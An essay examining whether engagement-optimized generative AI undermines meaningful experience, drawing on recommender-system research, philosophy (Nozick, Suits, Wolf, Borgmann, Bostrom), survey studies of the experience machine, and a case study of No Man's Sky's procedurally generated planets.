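# Does engagement-optimizing generative AI erode what makes experiences meaningful?

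## The claim and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video instead of retrieving existing material. Companies can tune it for engagement, which means choosing or training its output to increase measures of use such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. They have tuned feeds of posts and videos this way for years. Some critics fear that endless material, tailored to one person and tuned to hold their attention, erodes what makes experiences meaningful.

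Take an imaginary story app. It tracks how fast its reader scrolls and where she pauses, and whenever her attention dips it writes a new chapter to win her back. If she misses a character who died, the character turns out to have survived. If she betrays a friend in the story and feels bad about it, the friend forgives her. There is no last page. Suppose that she enjoys the app, opens it every evening, and after some months feels that none of it mattered. The critics' explanation of that feeling has three steps:

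1. Limits, lasting results and answerability contribute to meaning.
2. Optimizing for engagement removes these features or leaves them out.
3. Users do not restore them by their own choices.

Each step could fail while the others stand. The first rests on three terms.

| Term | Definition | In the story app |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A limit on how much of something can be had, or on how easily it can be had | The story ends, or a chapter comes only once a week |
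| Consequence | A result of a person's choice that lasts and constrains what can happen next | A character who dies in chapter three stays dead |
| Accountability | Being answerable to someone who can object, withhold approval or ask for amends | Another person in the same story can resent the betrayal and say so |

The second step is not true by definition. Optimization keeps whatever raises measured engagement, and that may include limits, since a cliffhanger or a weekly release can bring people back. The step holds only where a limit adds meaning but lowers engagement. For example, a character's permanent death would fit if it made the story matter more but also made some readers close the app.

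Even a measure meant to protect users can increase engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a digital well-being campaign that changed what a platform's recommender showed. The change pushed the system to try content outside its usual range. It could then learn better matches between content and users, and the evidence is consistent with engagement rising instead of falling as a result. The experiment measured behavior, so it does not establish whether users were worse off.

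As for the third step, the reader could close the app or ask it for an ending. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, doubt that in-the-moment choices are a good guide here. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they question the assumption that what users prefer during a conversation also benefits them over time. Design also matters because infinite scroll and autoplay remove the natural points at which people stop, according to CFG's policy report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*.

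But people do sometimes choose differently when a tool helps them. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that lets social media users reflect on their feed and state what they want more of. Its users saw more of that content than a comparison group did, and spent a larger share of their watch time on it. This is weak evidence that step three depends on design, because the analysis of trends over time had only 15 participants.

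### From ranking to generating

A recommender starts with a finite catalogue *C*. For each item *x* in the catalogue, a model predicts how a given user *u* will respond, and the system shows the item with the highest prediction:

*x\** = argmax over *x* in *C* of E[*y* | *x*, *u*]

Here *y* is measured engagement, for example minutes watched, and E[*y* | *x*, *u*] is the average *y* expected when user *u* sees item *x*. Real systems are more complicated than this. In the standard industrial design that *LIGE-GR* (2026) describes, the model predicts several signals for each item, such as the chance of a like. A second formula combines them into one score, and the user gets the items with the highest scores. Small improvements matter a lot when a system has many users. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.162% in retention,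 the share of users who come back after a given time, and equates it with roughly one million additional daily users.

A generator replaces *C* with *G*, the set of everything it can produce. If *G* includes everything in *C*, the highest predicted score in *G* is at least as high as the highest in *C*, and usually higher. For example, the story app can write a detective novel set in the reader's home town, with chapters the length of her bus ride, even if no bookshop stocks one.

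That inequality concerns the predicted score only. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the utility a user gets from a system's output and the operator's estimate of it. A wider search raises the estimate, but it also gives more chances to find an item that scores well because the estimate is wrong. *CHASE* (2026) simulated documents being rewritten repeatedly to rank higher with a language model. Across six subject areas, the features associated with a high rank became less aligned with independent judges' assessments of quality. The simulation modeled documents competing for rank, not a reader using an app, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect.

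No company searches all of *G*. Developers train the generator so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose platform has over 400 million daily users. It infers a user's interests, turns them into a shot-by-shot script, and has AI agents produce the video. The training reward for a candidate video is, in slightly simplified notation:

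*R* = *R*(feedback) − Σ λ(c) · max(0, τ(c) − *R*(c))

*R*(feedback) covers clicks, likes, purchases and predicted engagement. The sum runs over two constraints *c*, video quality and fit with the user's interests. Each constraint has a threshold τ, and a video that falls below it loses reward in proportion to the shortfall, with weight λ. If a video meets both thresholds, its reward depends only on feedback.

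This formula has no term for a limit, a lasting result or whether anyone is answerable, so these affect training only if they change the feedback. The system is a working example of the "leaves them out" half of step two. However, it is an advertising system, and few people would look for lasting consequences in advertising. In live tests it raised ad revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong recommender that chose from existing videos.

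The Kuaishou system does not yet work like the story app, because a video takes about 180 seconds to make. The company instead generates videos in advance, stores them, and serves the nearest match while new ones wait in a queue. Text is quicker to produce, and Meta has trained a text generator on data about how ads performed. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a large test in which the trained model significantly raised click-through rates.

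The remaining element is the dip in attention. In an older recommender, engineers had to anticipate each new kind of fact and build it in before it could affect the result. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a generative system can take in almost any fact about the user's situation, such as "She has started to skim", in plain language while it is serving them. But the paper argues that supplying everything can backfire, because the system also applies parts that the provider did not intend it to use.

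### Meaning, satisfaction and flourishing

Psychologists who study meaning mostly ask people about meaning *in* life, an experience people can report, rather than the meaning *of* life. Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, divide meaning in life into three parts. Coherence is the sense that one's life is understandable. Purpose is the sense of having core goals and a direction. Significance is the sense that life has inherent value and is worth living.

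Some researchers use "mattering" instead of significance, and the difference is relevant to accountability. *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning* (Martela and Steger, 2023) defines significance as the value of a life to the person living it, and mattering as its value to something beyond that person. In the paper's surveys, the two overlapped but were partly distinct. The story app might well make an evening feel significant to its reader, but more or better chapters do not settle whether the evening matters to anyone else.

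Satisfaction, by contrast, is how well an experience met a person's wishes. In practice, it has been hard to separate from meaning. King and Hicks (2021), in *The Science of Meaning in Life*, note that two early questionnaires had many items that reflected positive mood, such as whether everyday tasks were a source of pleasure. The most widely used scale today avoids such items, though its scores still rise with good mood. A study that finds an app "meaningful" may therefore partly reflect how much people liked it.

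Flourishing, the broadest of these terms, means a life going well overall, including relationships, competence, purpose and pleasure. Many psychologists count meaning as one component of it. A pleasant evening with the app could leave a person's flourishing unchanged, or lower it if the evening took the place of dinner with a friend.

Research on meaning also complicates the critics' case, because meaning is common. King and Hicks cite a Gallup poll of 132 nations in which, averaging across nations, 91% of respondents said their life had a special purpose or meaning. People report more meaning while following their daily routines, and King and Hicks suggest that even favorite TV shows may contribute. In one experiment, people who saw photographs of trees in the order of the seasons reported more meaning in life than people who saw less coherent material. None of these sources of meaning requires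 scarcity or high stakes. An app that supplied a regular, coherent story every evening might add a little meaning, at least until it began changing earlier events in the story to keep the user reading.

The questionnaires are about the meaning of a person's life as a whole, while the claim is about particular experiences. King and Hicks list the relation between the two among the field's open questions.

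### Self-determination theory

Later arguments about games, work and chatbots often draw on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. On this theory people do well when three needs are met:

- **Autonomy** is acting from one's own will. A teenager who takes up the drums because she wants to has it; one whose parents make her practice may not.
- **Competence** is being able to do things and getting better at them. A home baker feels it when a loaf finally rises after two flat ones.
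- **Relatedness** is caring for others and having them care in return, as with a neighbor who notices that you have been away and asks whether you are all right.

Activities that meet these needs tend to support intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake and not for a separate reward.

The theory does not require scarcity, but it supports some limits indirectly. Competence requires a task that can go wrong, so a story in which every choice works out gives the reader nothing to be good at. Autonomy is compatible with a strict rule that a person freely adopts, and someone with a thousand options can still feel pushed around. The theory therefore supports step one only for limits that people accept as their own and that leave room for skill.

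*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's view that meaning depends on the effort and emotional investment people put into things.

### Why games serve as evidence

Game designers routinely make an item rare or common, or death permanent or reversible, and then watch what players do, sometimes across millions of people and several versions of the same game. Few researchers could run a similar test outside games by removing lasting consequences from someone's life.

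Video games were also early to use endlessly generated content. At a developers' conference in 2005, the designer Will Wright predicted that making content by hand would cost too much in labor to keep up with players' demand (Chia, 2022, *The artist and the automaton in digital game production*). His solution was procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes the game's content, usually from rules and a random seed. Players have since had years to judge worlds made this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a TikTok video in which Felix Nolan complained of one such world that "there's so much to explore and nothing to find". Nolan thinks things in a game are worth finding because someone made them for a reason.

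The main weakness in the inference from games to the rest of life is that players choose to play. People who enjoy permanent loss seek out games that have it, and everyone else plays something different, so the satisfaction of those who remain is little evidence of what a limit would do to people who never asked for it. Players can also quit, and when a character dies they lose hours, not a livelihood. Much of the data also records purchases and playing time, which measure engagement, while the claim is that engagement and meaning can diverge.

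### The case for abundance

Defenders of generated media can begin with access, since people who could never pay an illustrator or a film crew can now make what they had in mind. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) write in *Dream Machine* that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can make work that approaches the surface quality of a full studio's work from 2020. When the means to make such work were scarce, that teenager could not have made it, and it is hard to see what meaning the scarcity gave her.

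Audiences also gain choice. A fixed catalogue serves common tastes best, and a reader who wants crime novels in a small language may find only three. Abundance doesn't rule out limits, because users can request them. A reader could ask the story app for a story of exactly twelve chapters in which characters who die stay dead. If she never asks, perhaps she didn't want those limits, and a critic who wants to impose them on her needs a better reason than a general preference for difficulty.

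The most interesting argument on this side is that a day has 24 hours no matter how much AI generates. Long before generative AI, there were more books than anyone could read in a lifetime, so for most readers the supply of stories stopped being the limit generations ago. Attention is still scarce, and an hour spent on one story is an hour not spent on another. On this view, endless generation can only change what fills those hours, and stories that fit the reader's tastes more closely may fill them better.

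The argument is right that the total number of hours is fixed, but it doesn't settle how they are divided. Engagement optimization aims to raise one app's share, which can grow at the expense of sleep, friends or a harder book. According to *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026), Meta says that its latest AI recommendation systems have increased the time people spend on Instagram. The objective matters more when hours are fixed, because every minute one system gains is taken from something else.

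Better fit is not guaranteed either. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, classed 59% of the videos shown to new TikTok accounts as AI-generated junk. A new account has no viewing history, so the figure describes what TikTok shows before it has data on the user's tastes. It suggests that a larger supply can make good material harder to find, at least at first.

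## The experience machine and the utopia of games

The case for abundance assumes that tailoring a story more closely to a reader makes it better for her. Two philosophers took that assumption to its extreme in the 1970s. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that supplies any experience a person wants, and thought people would refuse it. Bernard Suits imagined a society where nobody lacks anything, and thought people there would spend their time playing games.

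### Nozick's machine

*The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, which companies have compiled by studying other people's lives, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

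Nozick argues against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true, anyone offered the experience machine should plug in. If people refuse, and would still refuse after thinking it over, the most likely explanation is that they care about something besides how life feels.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines them to a world that other people made, without contact with any deeper reality.

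He then imagines further machines that repair these faults. A transformation machine turns its user into any sort of person she wants to be. A result machine produces any result in the real world that she would have produced. If she would have founded a hospital, the machine founds it, and the hospital treats real patients. Nozick still finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. If he is right, a lasting result is not enough, and it has to come from something the person did.

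Nozick's experience machine argument doesn't depend on scarcity. In a 1989 restatement, he even gives the machine a random device so that users can have uncertainty if they want it. The argument does involve accountability, through the example of an artist who takes pride in his work while critics and friends only pretend to admire it. Few people would want that life for their children, however happy it felt. The example suggests that praise is worth having only from people who could have withheld it.

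Nozick's argument applies to generative AI more narrowly than some critics might hope. He asks about plugging in for life, and he allows that limited doses might be quite acceptable or even teach a person something. The reader of the story app knows that she is reading fiction, and she can stop and go to dinner. His argument counts against spending her life this way, and against any app that leads her to think she has an admirer when she doesn't, but it gives her little reason to avoid one evening of made-up stories.

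### Who would plug in?

The argument depends on people refusing the machine for the reasons Nozick gives. Dan Weijers tested this on first-year marketing and philosophy students, and reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario (84%) preferred reality. But their written explanations were often irrelevant to his argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

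Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, could also explain why people refuse the machine. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives an everyday example. Researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap for free, but only about 10% did. Someone who refuses the machine may likewise prefer her current life just because it is the one she already has.

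Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, tested this in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He told undergraduates to imagine that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they know, whether or not it is real.

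Only 24 students answered each version of the study, according to Weijers (2019) in *There's No Place Like Home*, so one changed answer would move a result by about four percentage points. Unplugging also meant losing everyone the student had ever known, and reluctance to do that isn't obviously a bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the scenario makes the machine the familiar option, so status quo bias remains but now favors staying in.

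Weijers tried to make the two options equally familiar. In his scenario, a stranger named Boris has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine half far more. Of 82 students, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than the share who accepted Nozick's original offer.

Status quo bias explains some of the refusals, but probably not most of them. Weijers changed the scenario in steps and attributes 12 points of this gap to neutralizing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. An earlier round in 2011 also found a difference of about 12 points from the status quo change. Choosing for a stranger may weaken the bias too, so the bias could account for as much as 24 points, and the split might differ if the steps came in another order. Even so, about 45% of students chose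 reality for Boris, although the machine offered him a much more enjoyable life.

Rowland noticed that Weijers had made the machine far more pleasant than reality. Someone who values reality could still choose the machine because they value the extra pleasure more. So Rowland rewrote the scenario to make both lives equally happy and gave it to 81 online participants. This time, 73 of them (90%) chose reality for Boris.

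One flaw in that survey is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A second problem, which is harder to answer, is that choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure if both lives feel the same, so even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose reality in case hedonism is wrong. The result shows that people prefer reality when they lose no pleasure by choosing it. The Boris and prison results suggest that many would give up reality for enough pleasure, or to escape enough misery.

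A later experiment led Weijers to conclude that people matter to us more than reality does. American online participants read an offer of a permanent place in a machine that simulates improved versions of their friends and family. Of 140 participants, 42% thought it best to accept. In another version, their real friends and family had all entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached. Of the 101 participants who read that version, 68% thought it best to accept. The experiment tested the importance of company, so it doesn't show whether participants would miss being answerable to anyone.

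Finally, the machine itself may put people off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that makes life feel better without changing what a person perceives. A story app also leaves its readers in the ordinary world, so surveys about a sealed tank probably overstate how much they would object to the app. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But those users share Second Life with other real people, unlike someone alone in a tank.

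### Suits's utopia

In Aesop's fable, the ants work all summer and survive the winter, while the grasshopper plays and starves. Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978) makes the Grasshopper the wise one, who defends his way of life even though it is about to kill him. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits describes prudence as giving up something good, such as leisure, only when that is necessary for something better, such as survival. The Grasshopper argues that ideally nobody would have to make such a sacrifice, so the goal of work is a world without work. Suits asks what people would do in that world.

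His answer depends on his definition of a game. Playing a game, in the short version that Research Outreach quotes, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has four parts:

- **A goal** that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball through a hoop.
- **Permitted means** of reaching it, such as dribbling and throwing.
- **Rules** that forbid more efficient means.
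- **An attitude**: the players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* illustrates this with a team that brings a ladder onto a basketball court. The team would get the ball through the hoop very reliably, but it wouldn't be playing basketball.

In Suits's utopia, machines supply every good on demand and have already answered every scientific question. One resident, John Striver, gets bored and wants to build houses. Another, William Seeker, wants to do science without looking up the answers. The Grasshopper points out that Striver could have a house immediately, and Seeker could have his answers. They choose a slower way for the sake of the activity, so both are playing games.

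This helps both sides of the argument about generative AI. It suggests that obstacles matter so much that people who had everything would put some back, which supports the critics. But it also suggests that the obstacles need not be natural or imposed, as the defenders argue. Since houses are no longer scarce, Striver's only limit is one he has set himself. On Suits's account, the reader would lose nothing by choosing the rules of her twelve-chapter story herself.

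Suits had his own doubts. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people learn they have only been playing games and decide their lives are not worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones and eventually ban the machines. Obstacles may lose some of their power once people know they are unnecessary.

Philosophers also disagree about how much Suits proved. Thomas Hurka accepts that playing games is good in itself, but as one good among many and not the supreme one. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), considers whether Suits was recommending his utopia of games or only predicting it. If technology keeps taking over tasks, people may end up living in such a society whether or not it is ideal.

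Nobody in Suits's utopia gains when a player breaks the rules, but the provider of an engagement-optimized app can gain when a reader gives up the limits she set for a story. If her attention dips in chapter nine, the app is likely to revive a dead character or offer her a thirteenth chapter, even if she has ruled both out. She can refuse, but she may have to refuse every evening. Chosen limits can serve the purpose Suits gives them only if the provider does not interfere with them.

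### Worth, points and practices

Suits cares about how people pursue a goal and little about what the goal is. Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), thinks the goal matters too. On her view, a life is meaningful when a person actively engages with things worth engaging with, and loves doing so. She considers Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill forever. If the gods gave him a drug that made him love the work, Wolf thinks he would be happier, but his life would not be meaningful, because rolling the rock achieves nothing of value.

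This is a stricter standard than the psychologists' questionnaires, on which a contented Sisyphus might score very well. One objection is that someone has to say what counts as worthwhile, and Wolf admits that she has no theory of that. Her view does not rule out generated stories, since a reader can engage actively with a good one, but it implies that the reader's enjoyment and the hours spent reading are not enough to show that the story was worthwhile.

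C. Thi Nguyen is more sympathetic to games in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He argues that game designers shape agency by deciding what the player will want, what she can do and what stands in her way. A chess player cares intensely about checkmating her opponent for a couple of hours, and then she stops caring. Often she takes up the goal only for the sake of the struggle. A designer can therefore make an obstacle valuable even if nothing outside the game depends on overcoming it.

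Nguyen also warns of value capture, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, often a number, and the simple version replaces them. For example, she takes up running for her health and ends up running for the step count. In a game this simplicity does little harm, because she puts the goal aside when the game ends. An app that counts her streak of consecutive evenings has no such end. It could have rules, obstacles and points, and so pass Suits's test, while leading her to care more about the streak than the stories. Adding difficulty to an app therefore doesn't guarantee that it serves its users.

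Albert Borgmann is concerned with what disappears when a good becomes easy to get. Hildebrand's *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI* explains Borgmann's idea of the "device paradigm". A device delivers a commodity, such as heat or music, but requires almost no skill, strength or attention from the user. Its workings are hidden, and few people mind as long as the commodity is, in Borgmann's words, "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy". Building a fire or playing music together provided these goods too, but it also required skill and involved other people. Borgmann calls such activities focal practices, and a device can replace one without anyone deciding to give it up.

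Hildebrand extends this to generative AI. When a chatbot outlines an essay, the user gets the outline without the inquiry that would have led to it. Hildebrand accepts that some such losses are harmless, since hardly anyone misses long division, but worries that people will lose habits of inquiry and collaboration that they would want to keep. Hildebrand argues for this prediction but offers no measurements to support it.

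On Suits's definition, someone who has central heating and builds a fire anyway is close to playing a game. That isn't good enough for Borgmann, because the old hearth brought a household together by providing heat that everyone needed. Each person had a job, and the others noticed if the wood box was empty. A fire that one person lights for pleasure still takes skill, but the rest of the household depends on it much less. Choosing an obstacle seems to restore effort more easily than it restores other people's reasons to rely on the person who chose it.

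### Life after scarcity

Danaher and Nick Bostrom have both written books about what people would do if machines could do nearly everything better. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of work. Of the futures he compares, he prefers one in which people devote themselves to games and virtual worlds. Little in these worlds affects anyone's survival, but the skills and friendships people develop there are real.

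*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this mistakes the feeling of meaning for meaning itself. Its example is a warehouse manager whose work has meaning because real trucks arrive or fail to arrive, and other people's livelihoods depend on it. A perfect simulation would feel the same, but nothing would depend on it. The essay offers little argument for this view, though the example will persuade anyone whom Nozick persuaded.

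The objection is weaker against games that people play together. A goalkeeper who skips the final lets down ten teammates who trained all season. Nobody goes hungry, but her teammates can resent it and tell her so, which makes her fully accountable to them. The objection is much stronger against a world that an app generates for one person, because no one in that world is really let down.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) argues that technology in a "solved world" could make much of leisure pointless, as well as eliminating jobs. For example, people would have less reason to exercise if a pill made them just as fit. Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive. People could set themselves artificial goals, as Suits's players do, and they could have purposes that come from their ties to others, because some things count only if a particular person does them. A bride may want her sister to write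 a wedding speech even if a machine could write a better one.

Danaher and Bostrom agree on a good deal, and both face the hard question of whether a limit still has force if the person who set it can lift it whenever she likes. Suits would say that lifting it spoils the game, so a player who wants to play the game has a reason to keep the limit. That reason may be too weak when she is tired at the end of the day and an app offers another chapter. A limit she has promised someone else to keep is stronger, because she can't release herself from the promise.

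All seven writers leave room for goods to be plentiful. Several of them do need some easy route to stay closed, which is a kind of scarcity, but the person can agree to close it herself. They differ more over consequence and accountability:

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Consequences that come from a person's own actions; approval from people who could withhold it | Scarcity |
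| Suits | Limits that players accept for the sake of the activity | Scarce goods, consequences outside the game, accountability |
| Wolf | Active engagement with something worthwhile, which will often have lasting results | Scarcity, accountability |
| Nguyen | Obstacles and goals that a player can put aside afterwards | Consequences outside the game |
| Borgmann | Effort and skill within a shared practice, and so some accountability to the others in it | Scarcity of the good itself |
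| Danaher | Chosen challenges, with real skills and relationships | Consequences for survival or livelihood |
| Bostrom | Chosen goals, and purposes that depend on other people | Scarce goods |

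## No Man's Sky and its 18 quintillion planets

In August 2016 Hello Games, a British studio of about a dozen people, released No Man's Sky, a video game with more planets than anyone could ever visit. Planets, at least, were as plentiful in the game as anything in Suits's utopia. The player lands on one, mines it for fuel and materials, upgrades a spaceship and flies to the next.

The game did not adjust its planets to hold anyone's attention. Bored and delighted players who landed in the same place found the same planet. The game therefore provides evidence about abundance but little about engagement optimization.

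### How the game makes a planet

The seed in procedural generation is a number. Fixed rules turn it into more numbers, and further rules turn those into a place. Suppose the first rule is "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". Seed 7 gives 6, and repeating the rule gives 1, 8 and 11. In a game, 6 could stand for a mild climate, 1 for a red sky, 8 for the number of legs on the largest animal and 11 for the depth of the sea. The numbers look random, but seed 7 always produces them, so it always produces the same planet.

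No Man's Sky does this with hundreds of rules. According to PlayStation Blog's *A useful primer on Hello Games’ incredible PS4 space odyssey* (2015), which the studio wrote, planets near their sun tend to be barren and distant ones cold. The console builds a planet when the player arrives, deletes it when she leaves, and rebuilds it exactly as it was if she returns. Gleiser (2015) quotes Sean Murray, the studio's founder, as saying that a planet did "sort of not" exist until someone visited it. But the rules have already determined where the planet's lakes are, and the game doesn't move one to please a visitor, as the story app would.

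No Man's Sky has 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 planets, which is 2⁶⁴, the number of values a 64-bit seed can take. At one planet a second, visiting them all would take about 585 billion years, or some 42 times the age of the universe.

Hello Games couldn't look at all the planets, so it sent out bots that returned short animations for the staff to check. Kate Compton, who worked on the planets of an earlier space game called Spore, had used a cruder method. *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports that she went through as many generated planets as she could and kept a list of the seeds that produced good ones.

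The technique was already decades old. In *The Future of Procedural Content Generation in Games*, Smith (2014) traces it to the dungeons of Rogue (1980) and the galaxies of Elite (1984). Elite shipped with eight galaxies, but its designers had planned far more, and Edge Retro reports that the publisher was uneasy about the larger number. In *We've Run Out Of Planets*, a talk given shortly after No Man's Sky came out, Cook quotes an explanation from The Guardian that 282 trillion galaxies would "rub the player's nose in the artificiality of what they were enjoying".

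Cook argues that such numbers don't measure variety. A map in the strategy game Civilization might have 84 × 52 = 4,368 tiles, each with one of eight kinds of terrain. That allows 8⁴³⁶⁸ maps, a number with 3,945 digits, while the number of planets in No Man's Sky has only 20. Most of those maps would be a jumble of ocean and desert that nobody would want to play.

### The launch

On launch day, 212,620 people were playing No Man's Sky at once on Steam, the main online store for PC games. PC Gamer's *212,620 people playing No Man's Sky at once* (2016) gives peaks of 133,022 for XCOM 2 and 44,271 for Doom, two other big releases that year. The number fell by 88% in less than two weeks, though PC Gamer's *No Man's Sky's player count has dropped 88 percent* (2016) says this was not unusual. Allen, in *No Man’s Sky Concurrent Steam Players Drops Below 1,000*, reports that the number of concurrent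 players stayed between 1,000 and 3,000 for most of September and then dropped further.

These figures leave out everyone who played on a PlayStation, and people may stop playing a good game for the same reason they stop reading a good novel, because they have finished it. Critics' accounts are better evidence of how the game felt. The Ringer (2016) complained of "mundane drudgery" because so much of the game consisted of gathering resources. Looking back two years later, The A.V. Club's *No Man's Sky is finally discovering signs of life* described a loop of farming materials, upgrading the ship and jumping to another planet to do it again.

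The reviewer for the Boston broadcaster GBH (2016) was not bored, and could happily have spent days looking for the right beach or cataloguing "chicken-headed space dinosaurs". These small private stories mattered more to the reviewer than the official goal of reaching the center of the universe.

Players complained mainly that the game lacked features Hello Games had shown or described, and that its planets felt alike. The first complaint led to an inquiry by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which received 23 complaints about the game's Steam page, according to GamesIndustry.biz. In November 2016 the regulator ruled that the page was not misleading. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the regulator expected buyers of a procedurally generated game to treat the trailers as examples of the kind of thing they would see. Where the game had nothing similar enough to what was shown,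 the regulator judged the missing material too brief or minor to affect a decision to buy. The ruling did not cover Murray's years of interviews, so it doesn't settle whether he promised too much.

The reviewer for the technology site Motherboard blamed "a willful misunderstanding of procedural generation" more than lies. Murray had told the reviewer in March 2016 that players would eventually notice the rules, such as a limit on how many legs a creature could have, but he hoped that by then they would be absorbed in the game itself. He said that players who were ten hours in were as excited by a barren planet as by a living one, because they were hunting for resources and new technology.

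Broken promises probably explain much of the players' anger but less of their boredom, since missing features don't make planets look alike. Compton told Motherboard that she had seen the backlash coming because Spore had gone through the same thing. Its developers had assumed they would succeed if the generation worked, then found that making the results meaningful was a separate problem. But Spore's marketing had also promised endless content, so the comparison can't show how much of the backlash came from broken promises and how much from boredom.

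### Oatmeal and kaleidoscopes

Compton calls a separate problem "10,000 bowls of oatmeal". She can easily generate 10,000 bowls with every oat in a different position, so that each bowl is mathematically unique, "but the user will likely just see a lot of oatmeal". The uniqueness that counts is perceptual, meaning that a person experiences the thing as one of a kind.

In the talk that Cross reports, Compton said a game can safely repeat its trees. For anything players are supposed to notice, she proposed asking whether someone would write fan fiction about it. By that standard, a few distinct creatures are worth more than any number that players can't tell apart.

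*Cognitively-Grounded Procedural Content Generation* (Cardona-Rivera, 2017) calls a related problem the "kaleidoscope effect". Every pattern in a kaleidoscope is new, but after a few turns the viewer understands what it can do and is no longer surprised. Unlike the oatmeal problem, which is about telling one output from another, the kaleidoscope effect is about learning the range of the whole generator. It would explain why boredom took time to set in. Motherboard's reviewer was awestruck at first, but lost interest on realizing that the planets were a mix of formulas.

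Cardona-Rivera adds that tailoring content to each player's preferences would not solve the problem, which is what makes any difference meaningful to players. This matters for generative AI because tailoring is its main attraction. But the argument comes from a position paper that includes no experiment.

Younès Rabii and Mike Cook have proved a theorem that helps explain why planets were so cheap to add. Rabii and Cook, in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, consider a generator *G* that takes inputs of a fixed length, always produces something, and never produces the same thing from two different inputs. They show that:

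|*G*| + P(*G*) ≥ K\*(*G*) ≥ P(*G*)

Here |*G*| is the length of the generator's code when fully compressed, which represents the knowledge its makers put in. P(*G*) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things the generator can make. K\*(*G*) is the complexity of the most complex of them, measured roughly by the length of the shortest description that would reproduce it.

If No Man's Sky fits these conditions, P(*G*) is log₂(2⁶⁴) = 64 bits, about as much information as eight typed characters. Its most complex planet can therefore contain at most 64 bits more than the rules do. Doubling the number of planets would raise that limit by one bit, and raising it substantially would require writing more rules. The theorem limits how much a planet can contain, but it doesn't determine whether a player will enjoy it, since even extremely complex things, such as television static, can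 be boring.

Some of the sameness was deliberate. Karth explains in *Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* (2019) that each planet has one type of environment, with its features spread fairly evenly, so that players could quickly tell what kind of planet they had found and would want to explore others. Unfortunately, players can also tire of a planet sooner when it is so easy to understand.

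Several remedies involve limits. Compton advises developers to narrow their goal, saying she can build a generator for trashy urban fantasy romances but not for novels in general. The developer Boris the Brave (2026) recommends making a dull generator more interesting by removing things instead of adding content.

### Differences that affect the player

The game designer Emily Short thinks the key question is whether generated material connects to anything the player does. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* argues that players soon recognize when material is only decoration and start to ignore it. In Short's game *The Mary Jane of Tomorrow*, the player trains a robot. If the player shows it a book about cowgirls, it starts talking in a funny accent, and if she teaches it botany, it becomes very particular about which apples go into a pie. The generated dialogue is varied, and it also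 shows the player a lasting result of her choices.

The robot's training is a small example of consequence. Short doesn't think every variation has to open up a new strategy, which would be very hard to design. She also thinks that generating content well often takes as much work as writing it by hand.

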